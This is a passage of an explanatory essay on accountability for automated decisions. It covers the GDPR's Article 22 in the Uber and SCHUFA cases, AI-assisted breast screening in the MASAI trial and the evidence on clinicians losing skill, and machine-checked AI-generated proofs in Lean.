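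Uber disputes much of this. It says that its policies include human review and a way to challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated a permanent removal. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator has published no total. The fine reflects Uber's size, because the maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the regulator set the fine at a little under half of that (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

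### Article 22 step by step

The idea behind the rule is older than most of the systems it now covers. A French law of 1978 prohibited court decisions that assessed a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and an EU directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The GDPR took it over as Article 22, which applies when three conditions hold together:

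1. There is a decision about an individual.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which means that no person played a meaningful part in it.
3. The decision has a legal effect, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit, or it affects the individual in a "similarly significant" way. The GDPR's own examples of such effects include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

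It makes no difference whether the software is a learned model or a single rule that closes any account below a certain rating. Losing one's income easily meets the third condition, so the dispute over Uber's suspensions is mostly about the second.

Other parts of Uber's business are harder to classify. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a document from a Dutch class action, a foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. Losing a few euros on one trip matters far less than being refused a loan, but a driver may complete thousands of trips a year, and together those decisions determine what he earns. A court that considered each trip separately would probably reach a different conclusion from one that considered the whole year.

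A company may still let software decide alone when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when she has given explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. These decisions may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

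Article 22 is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which left room to argue that a company can automate until somebody objects. Since 2017, European regulators have read it as a prohibition, so the company breaks the law as soon as the software acts, even if the driver never complains. This makes a large practical difference because few people know that software decided their case. The prohibition also requires a person to take part before the driver loses his account. Where an exception applies, the safeguards entitle him to human involvement only afterwards, if he asks.

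### When a credit score counts as a decision

In lending, a credit bureau often calculates a score that a bank then uses, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision. A woman whom a lender had turned down complained about SCHUFA, the largest German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

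The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with the person. If the score did not count as a decision, Article 22 would apply only to the bank, which would not know how the bureau had reached the score, and nobody would owe her a proper explanation.

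If an outside bureau supplied the bank customer's score of 540, and the clerk refuses nearly everyone below the bank's cutoff of 580, then under the ruling the bureau has made an automated decision about her, even though a person at the bank turned her down. This comes close to replacing formal authority with real authority as the legal test. But the ruling sets no percentage. A score that decides 95% of applications would surely qualify, but one that a lender weighs against a dozen other facts might not, and the bureau may not know how each lender uses its scores.

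In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled that this means an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

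For the customer who scored 540, such an explanation might be that two more years of credit history would have raised her score to 590. The bureau could find this out by changing one input and running the program again, even if nobody there could interpret the model's weights. The model's size is therefore a poor reason to tell her nothing. She would then know what to change, but would still have little basis for arguing that the score was wrong.

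The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of a formula it had not seen. An Austrian court applied the new ruling within three months and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

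### The value of a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by involving a person in the decision. The GDPR's duty to explain the logic applies most clearly to decisions under Article 22, so involving a person may also let the company avoid explaining how the system works.

A platform can have a human in the loop on paper without spending much money. Suppose its software proposes 10,000 suspensions a month. If an employee looks at each one for 20 seconds, the work takes about 56 hours, or a week and a half. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes, long enough to read the trip records and perhaps call the driver, would also count as having a human in the loop, but it would take 2,500 hours and about 16 full-time employees.

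European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require the person's involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, companies should also record how far people are involved and at what stage, so that an investigator can compare the record with what the staff actually do.

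Some drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued the company in the Netherlands. Uber answered that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications the employees had. The burden of proof rightly fell on Uber, since drivers cannot see how the team reviews their cases.

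The test works well against an obvious sham, but it is harder to apply to a conscientious employee who has the file, ten minutes to review it and the authority to change the decision, and who agrees with the software 98% of the time. She may agree because the software is good or because she has stopped checking. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) considers automation bias most relevant when an official works alongside an automated process, as she does. Frequent disagreement would not show that she was reviewing cases well either, since most of the American judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score. A regulator would learn more by slipping cases with known errors into her queue and counting how many she caught, but the 2017 guidelines do not require this.

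SCHUFA closes part of the loophole. If a bank draws strongly on a credit bureau's score, the bureau can no longer avoid the rule by pointing to the clerk at the bank who makes the final decision. The same reasoning ought to apply when one company both produces the score and employs the clerk, since otherwise a business could avoid the rule by doing everything itself. But the Court was dealing with two companies, and it reasoned partly that the one making the final decision lacked the information. A company that holds all the information could argue that its case is different.

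### Britain allows automation first

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A company or public body may now let software make significant decisions alone if it informs the person about the decision, lets her make representations, and gives her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers.

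The difference matters most when harm is immediate. A platform in Lyon should have a person review the case before it suspends a driver, unless an exception applies, whereas a platform in Leeds may let software suspend him first. He can then ask for a person to review the decision, but he is already losing income. The British rule does give companies less reason to invent a reviewer, because they can automate openly. A driver with a real right to contest his suspension may also be better off than one whose suspension an employee approved in 20 seconds. Companies still have some reason to invent a reviewer, though, because a company that can point to meaningful human involvement owes the driver none of these safeguards.

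British lawyers may also draw the line between a score and a decision differently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, describes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone, as strictly the stage before a decision. The SCHUFA ruling applied the rule on automated decisions to that stage when the score carries enough weight. British courts may take the ruling into account but need not follow it, since it came after Brexit. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people without redress, and that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

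### The duty to inquire

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older rule of public law can help when an official does take part in the decision. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools, so it had little time to choose pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

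The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he had acted unlawfully. Lord Diplock explained that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Huq would apply this duty to an official who relies on a machine's recommendation. As well as checking the facts of the individual case, the public authority would have to make reasonable inquiries into whether the system suits the decision and how reliable it is. The more weight its officials place on the recommendation, the further those inquiries should go. A council that uses a score to decide which families to investigate might need to know what data the model was trained on and whether anyone had tested it on families like those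 in its area. Unlike the safeguards in the GDPR, this duty would still apply when a human signs the decision.

The duty's weakness is the standard that courts apply. The authority decides how much to inquire, and a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. A council that had read the supplier's test results and asked nothing further might well meet that standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore questions whether the standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks it can cope, because once officials depend heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Craig's worry seems stronger in practice, since an authority that knows little about its software is also badly placed to recognise how little it knows. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme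 Court judge, has likewise said that the methods of judicial review are not yet fully adequate for scrutinising automated decisions. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it does not protect Uber drivers or bank customers.

A South African court has considered whom automated checks exclude, as well as the process behind them. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income. The state's social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts every month and refuses people who appear to receive more than R624, although a deposit may be a loan or money meant for somebody else. In Twala (2025), *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court in Pretoria accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud but held that they must be reasonable and fair. It struck down several of the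 grant's regulations as unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer said that human intervention in a system with 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", as Damons reports in *South Africa* (2026). As of 25 November, the judges had not ruled, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). If the ruling stands, the agency could not fix the problem by having an official approve each refusal, because the bank check would still count a loan as income.

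### Changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which companies may use them. It would also have allowed a company to call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would have made the contract exception much easier for companies such as Uber to use.

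The member states appear to have dropped the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that a draft compromise among the governments no longer included the changes. The European Parliament was still working on its position in June, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, and the original Article 22 remained in force in October. The Commission's wording could still return in negotiations, but it would need the support of the governments that removed it.

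The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits and the management of workers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell individuals when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the Act covers only AI, a platform might avoid these duties by using a simple program. A fixed rule that closes any account rated below 4.5 stars would probably fall outside the Act, although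 Article 22 covers it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a second part of the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would postpone them. The Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 that would also set a fixed date for the duty to inform individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Parliament approved the agreement in June, leaving only the member states' approval before publication. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it may be of little use to a refused borrower until the postponed rules take effect.

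## Cancer screening: when a machine reads the images

European law is meant to protect people who are refused a loan by giving them an explanation or a human reviewer. Doctors can decide whether to rely on something nobody fully understands by testing it on large numbers of patients and counting the outcomes. Researchers in Sweden did this with a machine-learning model that helps read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women without symptoms for breast cancer.

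European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one reader alone misses more cancers. This takes a great deal of work, yet in Britain fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, enrolled women at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, only 172 opted out. A computer assigned the others at random, half to the usual two radiologists and half to a procedure built around Transpara, a commercial model. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, describe the new procedure:

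1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score while she read the images. If it was 8 or more, she then switched on marks showing where the model had found something suspicious.
4. She decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. She could also take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

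The decision whether a second radiologist would routinely look at an image was delegated entirely to the software, but people decided whom to recall. Radiologists were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged in this way.

The Swedish researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score so that they would know how likely cancer was, whereas Dutch tax staff never saw the scores of the benefit claims they checked. The researchers expected fewer false alarms when the score was low and a more careful search when it was high. When a score is wrong, its influence on the radiologist becomes automation bias.

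### Cancers found at screening and afterwards

The first five rows below come from Hernström and colleagues, and the last three from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With the model | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
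| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| All women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists working with the model found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms.

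The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew too fast to be visible at the screening. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure raised this rate by no more than 20%. The rate under the new procedure was 0.88 times the rate under the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so the procedure met that target. But the range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the model reduces interval cancers.

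Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that screening caught. Screening with the model found 338 cancers and about 82 appeared later, a sensitivity of 80.5% (338 of about 420). Screening with two radiologists found 262 and about 93 appeared later, a sensitivity of 73.8% (262 of about 355).

Doctors diagnosed roughly 420 cancers in the model's group and 355 in the other, though two random groups of the same size should have about the same number. Screening found 76 more cancers in the model's group, but only about 11 fewer were found there afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without the model. Some of them would have grown by the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating those women harms them.

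The types of cancer found give mixed evidence of benefit. The net increase of 53 invasive cancers included 33 of grade I, the least aggressive grade. But radiologists using the model also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group, and they found no more of the low-grade growths that most often lead to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, interprets the overall pattern as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but later screenings will be a better test, because the model's group should then have fewer large cancers if earlier detection helped.

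### Why a trial can stand in for an explanation

Nobody can explain in terms a doctor would use how Transpara gets from an image to a score, and its maker keeps the code secret. Doctors have relied on drugs they understood no better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. A randomised trial makes it reasonable to rely on a drug or a model without knowing how it works. Because chance decides which patients' care involves the drug or model, the groups start out alike, and a large difference in their results is probably due to it.

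A convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they thought this would stop it from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because more of the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying than those who weren't taking them.

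Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the view that accuracy matters more than explanation "reliabilism". He says its rationale is consistency, since models are then judged by the same kind of evidence as other medical treatments. Its supporters can add that radiologists are partly opaque too. A radiologist may be sure that one shadow looks wrong and another does not, without being able to say why.

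Breast screening suits this argument unusually well because both false alarms and missed cancers are usually discovered. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and Sweden's cancer registry records the cancers that radiologists missed. Bail judges, by contrast, never learn whether someone they jailed would have come back to court. The main gap in the screening evidence is that researchers cannot observe which of the treated cancers were harmless. A mammogram also has no steps to verify, whereas mathematicians can have a program check every step of a proof.

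### What the trial leaves open

The comparison with drugs is weakest on stability, because a drug stays chemically the same after its trial while companies revise their software. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one model on images from one make of machine. The company had calibrated the model to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. If scores ran too low at another hospital, women who needed a second reader would not get one. The trial also took place in a programme that recalls few women by international standards, and the trial did not record participants' ethnicity.

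Results also depend on the procedure around the model. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review that pools earlier studies, found that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that used AI, rose by 13% in a Spanish one and hardly changed in several others. According to the review, such differences arise from where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements, and the time radiologists save also depends on the threshold. A hospital that buys Transpara but uses it differently from the MASAI trial therefore cannot count on the same results.

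A doctor also can't decide what to do about one patient from an average. Suppose the model gives an image a score of 3, but the radiologist sees a faint distortion that worries her. MASAI gives her good reason to think the model helps overall, but little help in judging whether this 3 is a mistake. For example, lobular cancer is often hard to see on a mammogram, and radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with the model and 40 without it. If the difference is real, she should give low scores less weight when she suspects lobular cancer. The difference could also be chance, and even with more than 100,000 women, the trial was too small to tell.

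*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of how a model works can make doctors more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Transpara's marks show only where the model found something, not why it looked suspicious. But the radiologist can examine the marked spot herself, unlike a bank clerk who has only an applicant's credit score of 540 to go on.

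Looking inside a model can also reveal a mistake before it hurts anyone. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. It had learned from hospitals that sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A trial that sent low-risk patients home would also have exposed the problem, but only after harming some asthmatics. Blackman, reviewing this debate, finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. That conclusion does not rule out the MASAI procedure, in which a radiologist reads every image.

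### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who work with a model for years may get worse at working without it, but they still need to do so when the model fails. In the MASAI trial, the AI system Transpara failed to score 368 examinations, which doctors then read in the usual way, without AI.

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a program in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The program was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the off days in the three months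 after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the program arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

Before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without its help. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to such help become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who did not take part in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

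But this was an observational study, so something besides the AI program may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 before the AI program was introduced to 1,382 after. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Withdrawal times would have helped to show whether the doctors were searching less carefully. The decline was steeper among the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the decline may have occurred because detection was unusually high in the earlier period.

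The results from days when the program was on raise another doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%, even though such programs had raised detection by about eight percentage points in earlier randomised trials. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them did worse than usual when they worked without AI. Both explanations could be partly right. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, and neither did the number of cancers found. The study justifies running a randomised trial of skill loss, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how large the loss is.

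### Other evidence on skill

MASAI could have the same flaw that Budzyń and colleagues suspect in the colonoscopy trials. Its radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If using Transpara made them worse at reading without it, the ordinary group's results would be worse and the model would look better than it is.

A rough check of the published rates gives no clear sign that radiologists got worse at reading without AI, although the trial was not designed to look for that. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,000 participants. Their rate for the whole trial was 5.0, which implies about 4.5 for the women who joined last. That is roughly 58 cancers instead of the 66 expected at the earlier rate, and chance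 often causes a gap of that size. Detection with AI rose over the same period, and Hernström and colleagues think radiologists may have been learning to use it well.

Laboratory work is less reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancers when they expected AI support. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz measured learning from a new task, so the result is more relevant to trainees than to experienced doctors. The same article reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for over a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten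 how to do several routine tasks, which suggests that skills can fade even when the automation doesn't use AI. In a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills, but that figure measures concern, not actual loss.

The argument from trials also depends on how radiologists are trained. MASAI tested the model together with 16 radiologists, all but two of whom had more than five years' experience reading screening images, so most had learned the work before the trial began. If the next generation learns from images the model has already scored, and learns less, screening could get worse without any change in the software.

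### Who answers for a missed cancer

A radiologist still decides whether to recall each woman, so the radiologist and the screening programme are accountable for a missed cancer. Ben Green's worry about the courts was that officials take the blame for systems they cannot effectively supervise. This worry applies less here because a radiologist has the images, the training and the power to disregard the score.

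Suppose an image scores 4, one radiologist clears it, and a year later the woman has a cancer that was faintly visible in that image. Under the old procedure, two people would have had to miss it. The radiologist can fairly answer for her own reading, but the programme should answer for choosing the threshold that left her without a second reader. It could point to MASAI, where screening with one reader for most women caught a larger share of cancers. This is a good defence of the policy, but it does not show whether a second reader would have found this woman's cancer.

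### Reading without a radiologist

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. As of late 2026, no health system appears to have let software clear mammograms without any human reader. Eye screening went further in 2018, when the American regulator authorised a program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's reading.

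Britain is still testing whether one radiologist with AI can be enough. Its EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will last three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Zhang reports that at least one radiologist will read every image, and that the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present method. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

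Some research supports giving AI a larger role. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports a Swedish study in which AI alone did as well as two radiologists. But two radiologists still discussed the images the model flagged before any woman was recalled, so the software did not make the final decision to recall.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal to send radiologists only the scans that a model rates as high risk. In a test on 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds 600 cancers a year, that would be about 16 women a year. The time saved might let radiologists find more cancers elsewhere, but a study of past scans cannot show whether they would, or how well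 they would read if they saw only scans that a model had flagged.

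## Mathematics: proofs that are checked but not understood

Doctors needed a large trial to judge Transpara, but mathematicians can check a single result, because a proof consists of steps. Traditionally, other mathematicians accepted a theorem because they had read the steps and understood why the proof worked. AI systems now produce correct proofs much faster than people can understand them.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers that its models had produced. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI. He thought the proof was almost certainly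 correct because a computer had checked it, but nobody yet seemed to understand it or almost any of the others.

### What a proof checker does

The computer check uses Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, is small enough for specialists to read in full. It checks that each step of a finished proof follows, under fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The rules are the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof.

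Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof then has three steps:

1. If m and n are even, then m = 2 × a and n = 2 × b for some whole numbers a and b.
2. Therefore m + n = 2 × (a + b).
3. Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is even.

If the author wrote 2 × (a × b) in the second step, the kernel would reject the proof. But if he mistyped the definition, so that an even number was one that equals 1 × k instead of 2 × k, every whole number would count as even. The same three steps would work with 1 in place of 2, and the kernel would accept them. The proof would be valid, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers, and only someone who read the definition would notice.

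A mistake that makes a theorem false is less dangerous. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it.

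People must also check that the code and the paper contain the same theorem. According to Xena, OpenAI released 722 papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily assume it did.

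The kernel can contain bugs, and Lean has had at least one that could have made it accept an invalid proof. Programmers reduce this risk by writing separate checkers and running the same proof through them. Lean can also list every axiom a proof uses, so readers can see whether the author assumed what he was supposed to prove.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, to describe the strong nuclear force with great success. But they calculate with approximations, and nobody had proved that an exact theory underlies them in four-dimensional spacetime. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) calls this a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof in late October 2026.

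OpenAI had given the proof to five outside experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and they decided to check it before distributing it. Mathematicians pressed them to publish. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the experts planned to release the Lean version first and keep back the 1,147-page written proof.

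The kernel had already checked the proof's steps, so the committee did not spend its time looking for faulty ones. In a statement of 3 November, its members said they were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

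A theory whose particles never interact can meet the general conditions for a quantum field theory, so a theorem that listed only those conditions would be too weak to show that anyone had constructed Yang–Mills theory. Only someone who knows what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory" would spot the gap.

Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker can detect this, because a step is equally valid whoever thought of it first. But researchers depend on credit for jobs and grants, and readers who want to understand a construction need to know where its ideas came from. The committee resembles a forum in Bovens's sense, because it examined and judged the work, but publicity was about the only consequence it could impose on OpenAI.

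The committee thought both problems justified a short, fixed delay before publication, so that a proof could appear with an account of what it establishes. Publishing at once would have let many more people look for the weak theorem, and might have exposed it sooner. The committee accepted that it should not set such a policy for itself. Until physicists agree on one, it will release material as it arrives, marked as unassessed.

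### A human proof with mistakes in it

The other large result of that autumn concerned the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had long accepted. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which takes up some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

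Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about four years to finish it.

Translating the proof exposed problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it differently.

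So human understanding of the older proof was incomplete too. Very few people can have read all of it, and most mathematicians who used the classification relied on a small group of specialists, much as a judge relies on a toxicologist. Those specialists turned out to be right about the theorem, but they and their referees had missed a real error.

The Lean version still depends on people for its definitions. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions a reader needs to know what the final theorem says. At a minute a line, a specialist could read those in less than three working weeks, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. If the code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the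 list, making the theorem false and a proof impossible. But if a definition were so loose that it let in groups that do not belong, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still pass, as with the mistyped even numbers.

### Checking a result without trusting its source

If the bank ran its scoring program again, it would learn only that the customer's score was still 540, not whether she would have repaid. A proof, by contrast, contains all the evidence for its theorem, so the user does not have to know how the AI system found it, how often the system is wrong, or whether its makers are honest. The kernel rejects bad proofs even if the system produces 99 of them for every good one.

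Mathematicians therefore delegate a narrower decision to the machine than the Australian government delegated to its aged-care tool. The kernel determines whether the steps are valid. People still decide what the theorem should say, whether it matters and who deserves credit.

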